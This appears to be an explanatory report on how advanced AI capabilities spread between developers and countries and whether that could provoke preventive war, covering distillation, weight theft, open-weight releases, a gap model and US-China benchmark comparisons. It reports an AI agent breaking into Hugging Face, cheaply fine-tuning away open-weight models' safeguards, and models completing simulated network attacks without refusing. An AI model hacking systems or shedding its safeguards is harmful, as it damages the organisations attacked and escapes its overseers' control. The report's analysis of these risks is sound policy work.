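# The Spread of Advanced AI and the Risk of Preventive War

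## What do proliferation and preventive war mean for AI?

Proliferation is the spread of a capability to states or other actors that did not have it. A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects a rival to grow stronger. Both terms belong to the study of international relations, where many of the modern examples involve nuclear weapons. In the past few years, security analysts have begun to apply them to artificial intelligence. They ask whether the most capable AI systems will spread beyond the few companies and countries that can now build them, and whether the shift in power that these systems may cause could lead one state to attack another, either before or during the shift.

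The worry is less about today's models than about what may come after them. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) defines that range as most economically useful cognitive work, and notes that some researchers avoid the term. Superintelligence, a more distant prospect, is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The vagueness of these terms could cause more trouble for governments than for scholars, since a state that fears its rival's AGI has to decide what would count as the rival having it.

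### How a frontier model is made and run

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. Developing one produces a very long list of numbers, called model weights, which set how strongly each unit in a large network of simple calculating units affects the units it feeds. The developer sets the weights by training the network rather than writing them by hand. The network produces gibberish at first. The developer runs an example through it, measures how wrong the output is, and uses an algorithm to adjust the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Training repeats these steps over billions or trillions of examples.

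The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides AI development into stages. Workers first gather and clean the data, much of it from the internet. Pre-training comes next and takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, mostly from specialised chips in data centres. A developer runs tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips for weeks or months to produce a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then refines the base model, using selected examples and rewards for good answers. Engineers connect the refined model to other software, such as web search and filters against harmful requests, and deploy it. The resources needed to build a leading system from scratch now cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

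A developer needs chips to train a model and then to run it for as long as anyone uses it. Each answer takes compute, and models that work through a long chain of reasoning before answering take more.

Companies release their models in two main ways. With a closed model, the company keeps the weights on servers it controls and lets customers send requests through a website or an API, which is a connection for other software. With an open-weight model, the company publishes the weights for anyone to download. The Chinese firm Moonshot AI did this with its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. If each weight takes up one byte, the whole model fills 2.8 terabytes and fits on a hard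 drive that anyone can buy, though the machines needed to run it at a useful speed are harder to get.

The ingredients of a frontier model can spread separately and in different ways. Chips are physical goods that have to cross borders. Methods spread through the people who know them. Weights are a file, which a company can publish or a thief can copy. Even when a model is closed, another developer can collect enough of its answers to train a new model with some of its ability, a technique known as distillation.

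### Possession, access and use

To say that a country "has" advanced AI can mean three different things. An actor possesses a model when it holds the weights and can run them on machines it controls. It has access when it can send requests to a model that someone else runs. It can use a model, in the sense that matters for the balance of power, when it can turn the model's answers into wealth or military strength.

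Access is the easiest to get but also the easiest to lose, because the owner can ration it, monitor it or cut it off. For this reason, Negele and colleagues worry that Europe, which hosts only about 5 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, will end up deeply dependent on foreign systems. Possession is harder to take away. Moonshot, for example, cannot recall the copies of Kimi K3 that others have already downloaded.

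Yet having an advanced AI model may give a state little power without the chips to run it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect a nation's power to depend on both how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. (Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang the founder of the data company Scale AI.) They reason that many capable AI agents, working without rest, would do the job of a skilled workforce, so money spent on chips would in effect buy labour. On this view, a state that can run ten million copies of a model has far more power than one that can run only a hundred copies of the same model.

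A state that can run an advanced model must still put it to good use. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), assumes that AGI exists or soon will, but argues that it would not automatically bring dominance. A state would have to apply it to particular valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and in some cases this might not be feasible. CNAS names five mechanisms through which AGI could shift power between the United States and China: economic growth and productive capacity, influence over the information environment, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI itself, and downstream political effects. Loss of control would reduce a state's power, and the political effects could too. A country that trails in developing models might also make up ground in applying them. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder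 to beat than any single lab*, describes American companies as making a bid for AGI, while China cares more about practical applications and spreading the technology through its economy.

### Preventive attack, preemptive attack and transition war

A preemptive attack is one a state makes because it believes its rival is about to strike. The standard example is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967, which began the Six-Day War. Egyptian forces had massed in Sinai, and Israel's leaders thought war was imminent and preferred to strike first.

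A preventive attack is the use of force, sabotage or a cyberattack now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. In 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak nuclear reactor in Iraq. Iraq was not about to attack Israel and had no nuclear weapon, but the Israeli government feared the reactor might enable Iraq to build one some years later. With AI, an attacker might spoil a training run with malicious code, cut a power line, or fire a missile at a data centre.

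Governments blur the terms "preemptive" and "preventive", and they have a motive to do so because international law accepts a truly preemptive attack as self-defence but usually condemns a preventive one. The American security doctrine of 2002 referred to "preemptive" action, but most scholars would class the 2003 invasion of Iraq as preventive.

A transition war is a war caused by an expected or continuing shift in power between states. The classic case is the war between Athens and Sparta, which Thucydides attributed to the growth of Athenian power and the fear it caused in Sparta. Transition wars overlap with preventive attacks, but a preventive attack may stop short of war, as the Osirak raid did. A transition war also need not begin with a strike on the source of the rival's growing power. It can grow out of a crisis over something else, which the declining state decides to fight over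 while it still can.

### The chain of reasoning

The argument that joins the spread of AI to the risk of war has four steps:

1. Advanced AI gives great economic or military power to whoever can use it.
2. One state gets there well before the others.
3. The others must then catch up quickly or face domination.
4. Before that is settled, somebody attacks.

Any of these four steps could be false, and the argument needs all of them, so it is weaker than it seems on a first reading. If, for illustration, an analyst judged each step 70 percent likely given the steps above it, the probability that all four hold would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 percent.

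Advanced AI might bring great power through military innovation as well as cheap labour. Hendrycks and colleagues see superintelligence as a way to speed up all military innovation at once, perhaps including the means to find submarines that now hide in the sea or shoot down missiles that now get through. CNAS's doubts about converting AI capabilities into military power count against this, or at least against it happening quickly. Negele and colleagues report that experts disagree about how far AGI would alter existing power structures, and there is no evidence from an actual AGI to settle the question.

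How much a lead in AI matters depends on how quickly AI adds to a country's strength, as well as on the length of the lead. A six-month lead would matter little if AI raised a country's strength by a few percent a year, but it could matter a great deal if AI took over AI research and each generation built the next one faster. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that states would race all-out because they expected the first to succeed to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. The more slowly capabilities spread, the longer the leader stays ahead and the more time its advantage has to grow.

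In its strongest sense, domination means a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others and keep that position. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish this from a lesser superiority, which would let a state subdue its adversaries in most contests but leave their nuclear deterrents intact. This difference matters because a country that can still destroy its rival's cities has a reason to tolerate being poorer and weaker. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of separately written papers, contains differing views on how great the danger is. The political scientist James Fearon argues there that AGI will give no state a reliable way to disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, so even a very large economic and conventional military lead would not make it safe to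 invade one. Miles Brundage, who writes on AI policy, thinks a state might feel compelled to strike first if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent.

The word "believed" is central to Brundage's point. Karl Mueller, in the same volume, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers think the technology can do, regardless of what it can actually do. If he is right, the chain of conditions is not quite what the multiplication above assumes. A government convinced that AI would bring great power could attack even if AI would not, and a real and decisive lead might provoke no attack because nobody noticed it in time. Sarah Kreps places most of the danger in the long period before AGI arrives, when states have to guess how far their rivals have come. She therefore thinks that a faster and more open race could be safer.

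An attack also has to look better than the alternatives. Hendrycks and colleagues consider AI projects relatively easy to sabotage, which makes attacking them more tempting. The usual case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. Katzke (2025) argues that these assumptions equally imply a danger of war between great powers. But Katzke thinks the situation is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back if it is confident that the other will too, so an agreement is worth pursuing.

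In this chain, the attacker could be the leading state as well as the one that has fallen behind. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether a state might go to war to deny a rival the advantages of AGI or to secure them for itself. CNAS recommends that the United States, which is ahead, run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

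### Who leads, and why the comparison is with nuclear weapons

At the end of 2026, the United States leads in AI and China is second. The research group Epoch AI estimates that China has lagged by an average of seven months since 2023. In December, *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026) reported that no Chinese model made the top ten in the latest ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and that nearly all of the top ten came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, came twelfth. The firm had made its tests harder in late October, and the same model ranked fourth on the older version, so the ranking depends heavily on the test. Gul counts three American companies at the frontier and dozens of Chinese companies producing competitive models, many of them open-weight. An attacker trying to halt Chinese AI would therefore have many targets to hit.

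Nuclear weapons are the usual comparison because they are the last technology that changed the balance of power so abruptly, and because states then spent decades trying to stop their spread. Volz and Metz (2026), in *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge*, reported that some observers likened Xi Jinping's September 2026 meeting in Washington to the superpower talks of the nuclear arms race. Hendrycks and colleagues argue for the comparison at length, and find comparisons with electricity or the printing press too mild because these leave out the danger to national security. Nuclear technology, like AI, has both civilian and military uses. It depends on uranium, a scarce input that states learned to track and withhold, and advanced chips might play that part for AI. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took 0.4 percent of American GDP, and Hendrycks and colleagues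 see a similar urgency in present spending on AI. The United States was also tempted by preventive action in the early 1960s, when it seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

AI differs from nuclear weapons in several ways that weaken the comparison. Other states can detect a nuclear test, but CNAS warns that the arrival of AGI may be neither discrete nor observable. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, point out that nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and visible infrastructure, while civilian and military AI are often the same thing. Companies also rent out the use of their AI models, which nobody does with warheads. Finally, a thief can copy a model's weights without removing the original, whereas stealing enriched uranium reduces the owner's stock.

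## How do AI capabilities pass from one developer to another?

A developer that has fallen behind can work out the leader's methods for itself, learn them from papers or new hires, or download a model that the leader has published. It can also steal a model, rent access to one, or train its own model on a rented model's answers. These channels differ in how much of the finished model they transfer, and so in how many chips and skilled people the receiver still needs.

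### Ideas and the people who carry them

In independent rediscovery, the follower learns from a rival's success only that a capability can be built. It can then spend heavily on the problem without fearing that there is no solution, but it has to supply its own chips, data and researchers.

Rediscovery may take only months. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes how OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek announced comparable models in early 2025, both very good at software. A few months later OpenAI and Anthropic released much better ones, and an update to DeepSeek's R1 model soon came close to matching them. This may not have been rediscovery, however. According to Just Security, David Sacks, the White House's lead on AI at the time, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Clear cases of rediscovery are hard to find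 because a follower can nearly always study the leader's product while developing its own.

Developers also learn methods from published research. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it published a paper on how it had trained the model to reason, and within weeks outside groups were getting similar behaviour from small models. They still needed chips and a base model, and matching R1 would have taken far more money and computing power. Papers also tend to leave out failed attempts and small engineering tricks.

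People carry know-how in their heads, so a developer that is behind can acquire it by hiring them, which takes about as long as recruiting them and putting them to work. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google from 2019 to 2023, founded an AI start-up in China while still employed there. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* reports that Ding told investors he was one of only ten people in the world who could replicate Google's AI supercomputing products. This was a sales pitch, and even an engineer who could replicate them would have needed a great many chips. Ding had also taken documents. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says a federal jury convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets.

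Staff often move between companies, and most of these moves are legal. Apple says in a lawsuit over hardware secrets that more than 400 of its former workers are now at OpenAI, according to Fox Business' *Apple accuses OpenAI of telling recruits to bring Apple prototypes to interviews*. That dispute is about devices, but AI researchers change employers too, and they keep what they know regardless of export rules.

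### Weights, published or stolen

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the finished product of another developer's training run. The download may take only hours, and running the model then takes a few competent engineers and far fewer chips than training it did. Özcan and colleagues point out that the weights usually come without the training data and the full code. The receiver can therefore use and modify the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch, and has only part of what it needs to develop the next generation.

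Users can cheaply remove an open-weight model's safeguards by training it a little further, and licence terms do little to stop them. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade.

Capabilities also pass from China to the West, as a case from July 2026 shows. An AI agent, which OpenAI later acknowledged as its own, broke into Hugging Face, the company whose site hosts most open models. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models over the internet, but the providers' safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack code. The staff then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released a month before, according to ElcomSoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face*. Hugging Face noted in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that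 running the model on its own machines also kept all of the attacker's data inside the company.

A thief who copies a closed model's weights still needs suitable hardware to run it, but avoids the whole cost of training. Reaching the weights could take long preparation, and there seems to be no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights. The nearest case is that of Ding, a former Google engineer who took more than 2,000 pages about AI infrastructure, according to SecureWorld's *Former Google Engineer Convicted of Stealing AI Trade Secrets for China* (2026). Those pages could help someone build an AI data centre, but they would still have to fill it with chips and train a model. In a more recent case, prosecutors allege that a former OpenAI engineer hid a recording device in an executive conference room to capture discussions of the company's technology, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI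 Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. That would also be a theft of ideas rather than weights. The lack of a confirmed theft of weights is only weak reassurance, since a government that had stolen a model would have strong reason to keep quiet about it, and the owner might never notice.

### Rented access and distillation

A customer who rents a hosted model receives only its answers. The customer needs no AI chips and little expertise, and can start within minutes, but the provider can refuse particular requests, as Hugging Face found. Providers cannot fully control who uses their models. Anthropic does not sell access to its model Claude in China, but its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes Chinese laboratories using Claude on a very large scale through firms that resell access.

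Anthropic thinks these laboratories wanted the answers for distillation, with Claude as the "teacher" and their own weaker models as the "students". A student picks up selected skills. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, concludes that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. It does stretch scarce chips further, because a developer can obtain the answer to a hard problem once and reuse it many times. Distillation can also use small amounts of data. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

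Distillation has legitimate uses. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) pointed out that the big companies routinely distil their own best models into cheaper ones, and that academics often distil commercial models for research. American developers object to rivals distilling their models without permission. *OpenAI says China's DeepSeek trained its AI by distilling US models* (Seetharaman and Arámburo, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent Congress a memo in February 2026 accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the work of American laboratories. Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic accused Alibaba of 28.8 million more exchanges between 22 April and 5 June,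 or about 640,000 a day.

Developers running these campaigns can switch to a new model quickly. When Anthropic released one in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A follower still has to train its student model afterwards, but it can start learning from the leader's latest public model almost as soon as it comes out.

It is much harder to establish how much of China's progress comes from distillation. In July 2026 the American government accused Moonshot of using both a distilled Anthropic model and banned Nvidia chips to develop Kimi K3 (OECD, *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model*, 2026). In September three American security agencies called distillation the core of Chinese companies' strategy for developing AI. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* lists the six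 companies they named, which include Alibaba and all three from Anthropic's February statement. China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the charge was groundless and the practice common everywhere (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

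All of these parties have an interest in the answer. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic also supports export controls on chips, arguing that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips. Chinese developers would like credit for their own engineering. The number of exchanges indicates how hard a company tried, not how much its model gained. DeepSeek, the most famous of the three companies in Anthropic's February statement, accounted for about 150,000 exchanges, or roughly 1 percent of the total. That could mean it relied on Claude very little, or that it chose its questions well. It seems that distillation has helped Chinese laboratories, but that nobody outside them can yet say by how much.

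Safeguards transfer less easily than capabilities. OpenAI warned in its memo that safeguards are often lost when a rival copies a model by distillation (Taipei Times, 2026), and Anthropic makes the same point. Capabilities can also pass to militaries. Researchers linked to the Chinese military have used the outputs of American models to train small, specialised systems that run on their own machines, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026).

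However, distillation helps developers less as they catch up with the leader, because a student model needs a better teacher to learn from. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that developers who rely on distillation too heavily will come to depend on other people's breakthroughs.

### A simple model of catching up

That limit is the main idea in a simple model of how a follower catches up. Let G be the gap in capability between leader and follower, in some arbitrary unit. The leader's own research adds v units a month more than the follower's own research does, which widens the gap. Each month, diffusion through all the other channels closes a fraction k of whatever gap there is. So the gap changes at the rate

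dG/dt = v − kG

and stops changing when kG equals v, that is, when G = v/k. With v = 1 and k = 0.1, the gap settles at 10 units. If the gap were 16, diffusion would close 1.6 units a month while the leader's research added only 1, and the gap would shrink. If it were 4, it would grow. Any departure from the resting level halves in ln 2/k months, or about seven.

The gap could widen if AI speeds up the leader's research, which raises v, or if secrecy slows diffusion, which lowers k. Each case in the table starts from a gap of 10 units.

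| Case | v | k | Gap at rest | Gap after 12 months | Months for a disturbance to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 0.10 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| AI doubles the leader's monthly advantage | 2 | 0.10 | 20 | 17 | 7 |
| Secrecy halves diffusion | 1 | 0.05 | 20 | 14.5 | 14 |
| Both | 2 | 0.05 | 40 | 23.5 | 14 |

Doubling v leads to the same resting gap as halving k, but the gap reaches that level twice as fast when v doubles. If the follower also uses AI to speed up its research, v rises by less, or not at all.

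In this model, theft of weights changes the gap all at once. Suppose the follower steals the leader's best AI model and the gap drops from 10 units to zero. If v and k stay the same, the gap is back to 5 units after seven months and to 7 after a year. One theft closes the gap only temporarily, so a follower that wants to stay level has to keep stealing or use the stolen model to improve its own research.

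The capability lag is measured in months and is distinct from the capability gap. Suppose the follower's own research adds 1 unit a month and the leader's adds 2, so that v is 1. At rest, the gap is 10 units, both sides advance by 2 units a month, and the follower is five months behind. If AI raises the leader's pace to 3 units a month, the resting gap doubles to 20 units, but the lag rises only to 6.7 months. The resting lag in this model cannot exceed 1/k, or ten months, however fast the leader goes, because a faster leader also gives the follower more to copy. Halving k at the original speeds helps the leader more on this measure, raising the lag to ten months.

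In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, builds a fuller model for a period in which AI takes over AI research. The follower again advances through its own research and through diffusion, which closes a fixed share of the gap each month. Gan sets that share at 10.6 percent, close to the 0.1 used above. If both sides' own research ran at constant speed, the gap would settle at the same v/k. In the full model, however, v keeps rising, so the gap never settles. Each side's research capacity doubles every year as its compute grows, and better models make research more productive, by up to tenfold between the point where AI automates machine-learning engineering and the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field.

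With both sides at full speed, Gan's equations imply that the gap in capability grows about elevenfold over the 18 months the leader takes to get from the first of those points to the second, while the follower's lag shrinks from six months to about five. A government that looked only at the lag would think the follower was gaining. Nobody knows how much wealth or weaponry a unit on Gan's scale corresponds to, so the elevenfold figure should not be taken as a measure of power.

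The simple model does reproduce one of Gan's results, that a follower takes longer to catch a leader who stops than the lag between them suggests. In the example with a five-month lag, the follower takes about seven months to catch up, because diffusion from the leader fades as the gap closes and the follower has to rely more on its own slower research. In Gan's scenario, a six-month lag takes twelve months to close.

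Gan's model also implies that diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start. Using this figure in the argument over Chinese distillation would be a mistake. Gan derives it from a six-month lag and a twelve-month catch-up time, both judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With constant speeds and the same catch-up time, the share would be 94 percent for a four-month lag and 58 percent for an eight-month lag. Diffusion in the model is also a general flow of knowledge from the leader, with no separate term for distillation.

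In both models, diffusion is smoother than it is in reality. An open-weight release makes a model's capabilities available all at once, and a follower far behind may lack the chips or staff to use what it could in principle copy. A leader can also keep its best model inside the company, so that rivals can distil only the weaker ones it sells.

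## How far and how fast have advanced AI capabilities spread?

Researchers measure the spread of AI mostly by giving models from different developers the same tests, and they report the result as a gap in score or a capability lag in months. In 2026 these measures gave very different estimates of the distance between the United States and China, from near parity in April to a gap of more than a quarter in December.

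### American and Chinese models

Epoch AI estimates China's average lag at seven months using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Since 2023, American developers have built every model at the top of the index, and China's lag has ranged from four to 14 months.

Even a single model's lag is hard to measure. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. That is between the scores of GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released in November 2025 and scores 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was eight months behind if matched to GPT-5 and five months behind if matched to Gemini 3 Pro. scaling01 describes this problem and prefers to fit a smooth curve through each side's scores, but a curve would not remove the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch AI's range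 for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159, which includes the score of GPT-5.5, released by OpenAI three days later.

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks in five fields and estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI committed to all nine benchmarks in advance, and two of them used unpublished questions. DeepSeek's technical report, which used benchmarks that the company chose, showed the same model roughly level with American models.

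Comparisons of raw scores often make the United States and China look closer. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index put the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent. In December, Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reported that the best Chinese model on Artificial Analysis's index, by then MiniMax-M4, scored 47 against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. That gap was 18 points, or 28 percent, up from 4 points in January.

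Part of that jump comes from a change in the test. The new version of the index gives 60 percent of its weight to unpublished questions and 55 percent to complex tasks in which the model works as an agent, and this exposed Chinese models' weaknesses in scientific research and software engineering. But the gap also grew on the new version, from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1.

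Developers can train towards public tests, on purpose or by accident, so CAISI's result and the new index are probably better guides than the 3 percent figure. China seems to have been roughly four to eight months behind for much of 2026 and to have fallen further behind in the autumn. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the lag could reach nine months.

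### Closed and open-weight models

In the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on Epoch AI's index. This was slightly more than the three months Epoch AI had found in October 2025 (Edwards and Emberson 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*). The leading open-weight models in this period were Chinese, so China's lag, measured the same way, cannot have been much more than four months.

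*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking alone. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and also tested it in "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model has to break into step by step. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older on the short tasks and one nearly seven months older on a long attack. That puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI did little to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

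### Who can train near the frontier

Artificial Analysis has tested models from 64 developers, but few of those developers are near the frontier. In the spring of 2026, Epoch AI scored at least four American companies (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta) and three Chinese ones (Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai) within ten points of the top score. Ten points is about nine months of progress at the recent pace. No other country had a company clearly in that group. Negele and colleagues put European developers 6 to 12 months behind the frontier at the end of 2025.

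Compute is more concentrated than models are. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that in March 2025 the United States hosted about 75 percent of the performance of the large AI clusters they could identify, and China about 15 percent. Their data covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world total and could easily have missed clusters whose owners kept them secret. Hosting compute is also different from controlling it, since American companies own data centres abroad and Chinese companies can rent foreign ones. Differences between companies may be even wider. Huxiu cites an estimate that one leading American laboratory has the equivalent of 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips, more than 36 times DeepSeek's total.

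A large advantage in training compute can produce only a small improvement in a model. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 120 times as much compute to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, as Moonshot used to train Kimi K2 Thinking, released four months later. Grok 4 scored only about 2 points higher. Epoch AI calls its Grok 4 figure speculative, but the difference in compute would still be large even if that figure were far off. America's advantage in chips may matter more for how many experiments its researchers can run and how many copies of a model it can deploy.

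### Why a steady lag can mislead

Once the best models solve nearly all of a benchmark, testers can no longer use it to tell them apart. Models that score 96 and 98 percent look almost level, although one makes twice as many mistakes as the other. Testers can write harder questions, but finding tasks that are hard enough and still easy to mark takes time and money. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, warns that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

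Public rankings also leave out most unreleased models. If American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do, China's true lag is longer than the published one, though outsiders cannot tell by how much.

The third problem is that the same lag in months means a larger gap in ability when progress is faster, as Gan's model illustrated. The best evidence that progress has sped up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, including the performance of unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025.

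METR estimates the speed-up at 1.9 times (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

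Epoch AI finds that the top score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. The pace for models without that training was 6 points a year. The table shows the gap in ability that a constant seven-month lag implies for a follower at different rates of progress.

| Speed of the frontier | Points a year | Gap at a seven-month lag |
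|---|---|---|
| Models without reasoning training | 6 | 3.5 |
| Frontier since September 2024 | 14 | 8 |
| 1.4 times faster | 20 | 11 |
| 1.9 times faster | 27 | 16 |

At METR's central estimate, the gap nearly doubles while the lag stays the same. The last two rows are only illustrations, because METR studied one company and the frontier as a whole may have sped up less.

### How fast Mythos-level hacking spread

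Hacking is a good capability to follow because AISI has tested many models on the same simulated networks, and because the first company to reach a new level tried to limit access to it. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and set up Project Glasswing, an alliance with other companies and rival laboratories, to test it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

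OpenAI came close to matching Anthropic's Mythos Preview almost at once with GPT-5.5, released on 23 April. AISI counts both models' jumps in hacking ability among the largest it has seen. According to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, a newer version of Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 in May, completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and solved a second network that no earlier model had solved.

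Chinese developers took longer. In June GLM-5.2 got about as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the previous November. Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it well below the newest American models. On the assessment's test of turning software flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models. It did not run code of its choice on the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the American models did so in 20.

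Three months later Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, and in November it published the weights. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, on three new networks with stronger defences. The two models performed about equally well, and neither completed the hardest network. A Chinese company therefore matched Mythos 5 four months after its release, and a month later the same ability was available to anyone who could download and run the weights. Measured from Mythos Preview in April, the delays were at most six and seven months. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42, according to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026).

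By then, the best closed models had become more capable. A week before AISI published its results for Kimi K3.1 Pro, its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two OpenAI models had broken into AISI's hardest network in every completed run. The network had stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Defenders with early access to Mythos had about half a year to find and fix flaws before a comparable model was free to download. They now face models that are better at attacking networks and may spread in the same way.

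### Does possession become power?

Many states have been the first to get a new weapon and then used it badly. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, set out adoption-capacity theory to explain who benefits from military innovations. He argues that an innovation's spread depends on how much it costs and how much an armed force has to change to use it. Change is easier for forces that are willing to experiment, define their main task broadly and have not had decades to develop fixed habits. Britain built the first true aircraft carriers, but the American and Japanese navies went further in building their fleets around them.

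Horowitz argues that when money is the main barrier to adopting an innovation, rich states adopt it first and the existing order changes little. A newer or poorer actor can overtake an established power if the main barrier is organisation instead. Training a frontier AI model is extremely expensive, but each open-weight release makes a good one cheaper to obtain. On Horowitz's theory, the advantage should then pass to whichever armed forces can reorganise to use these models.

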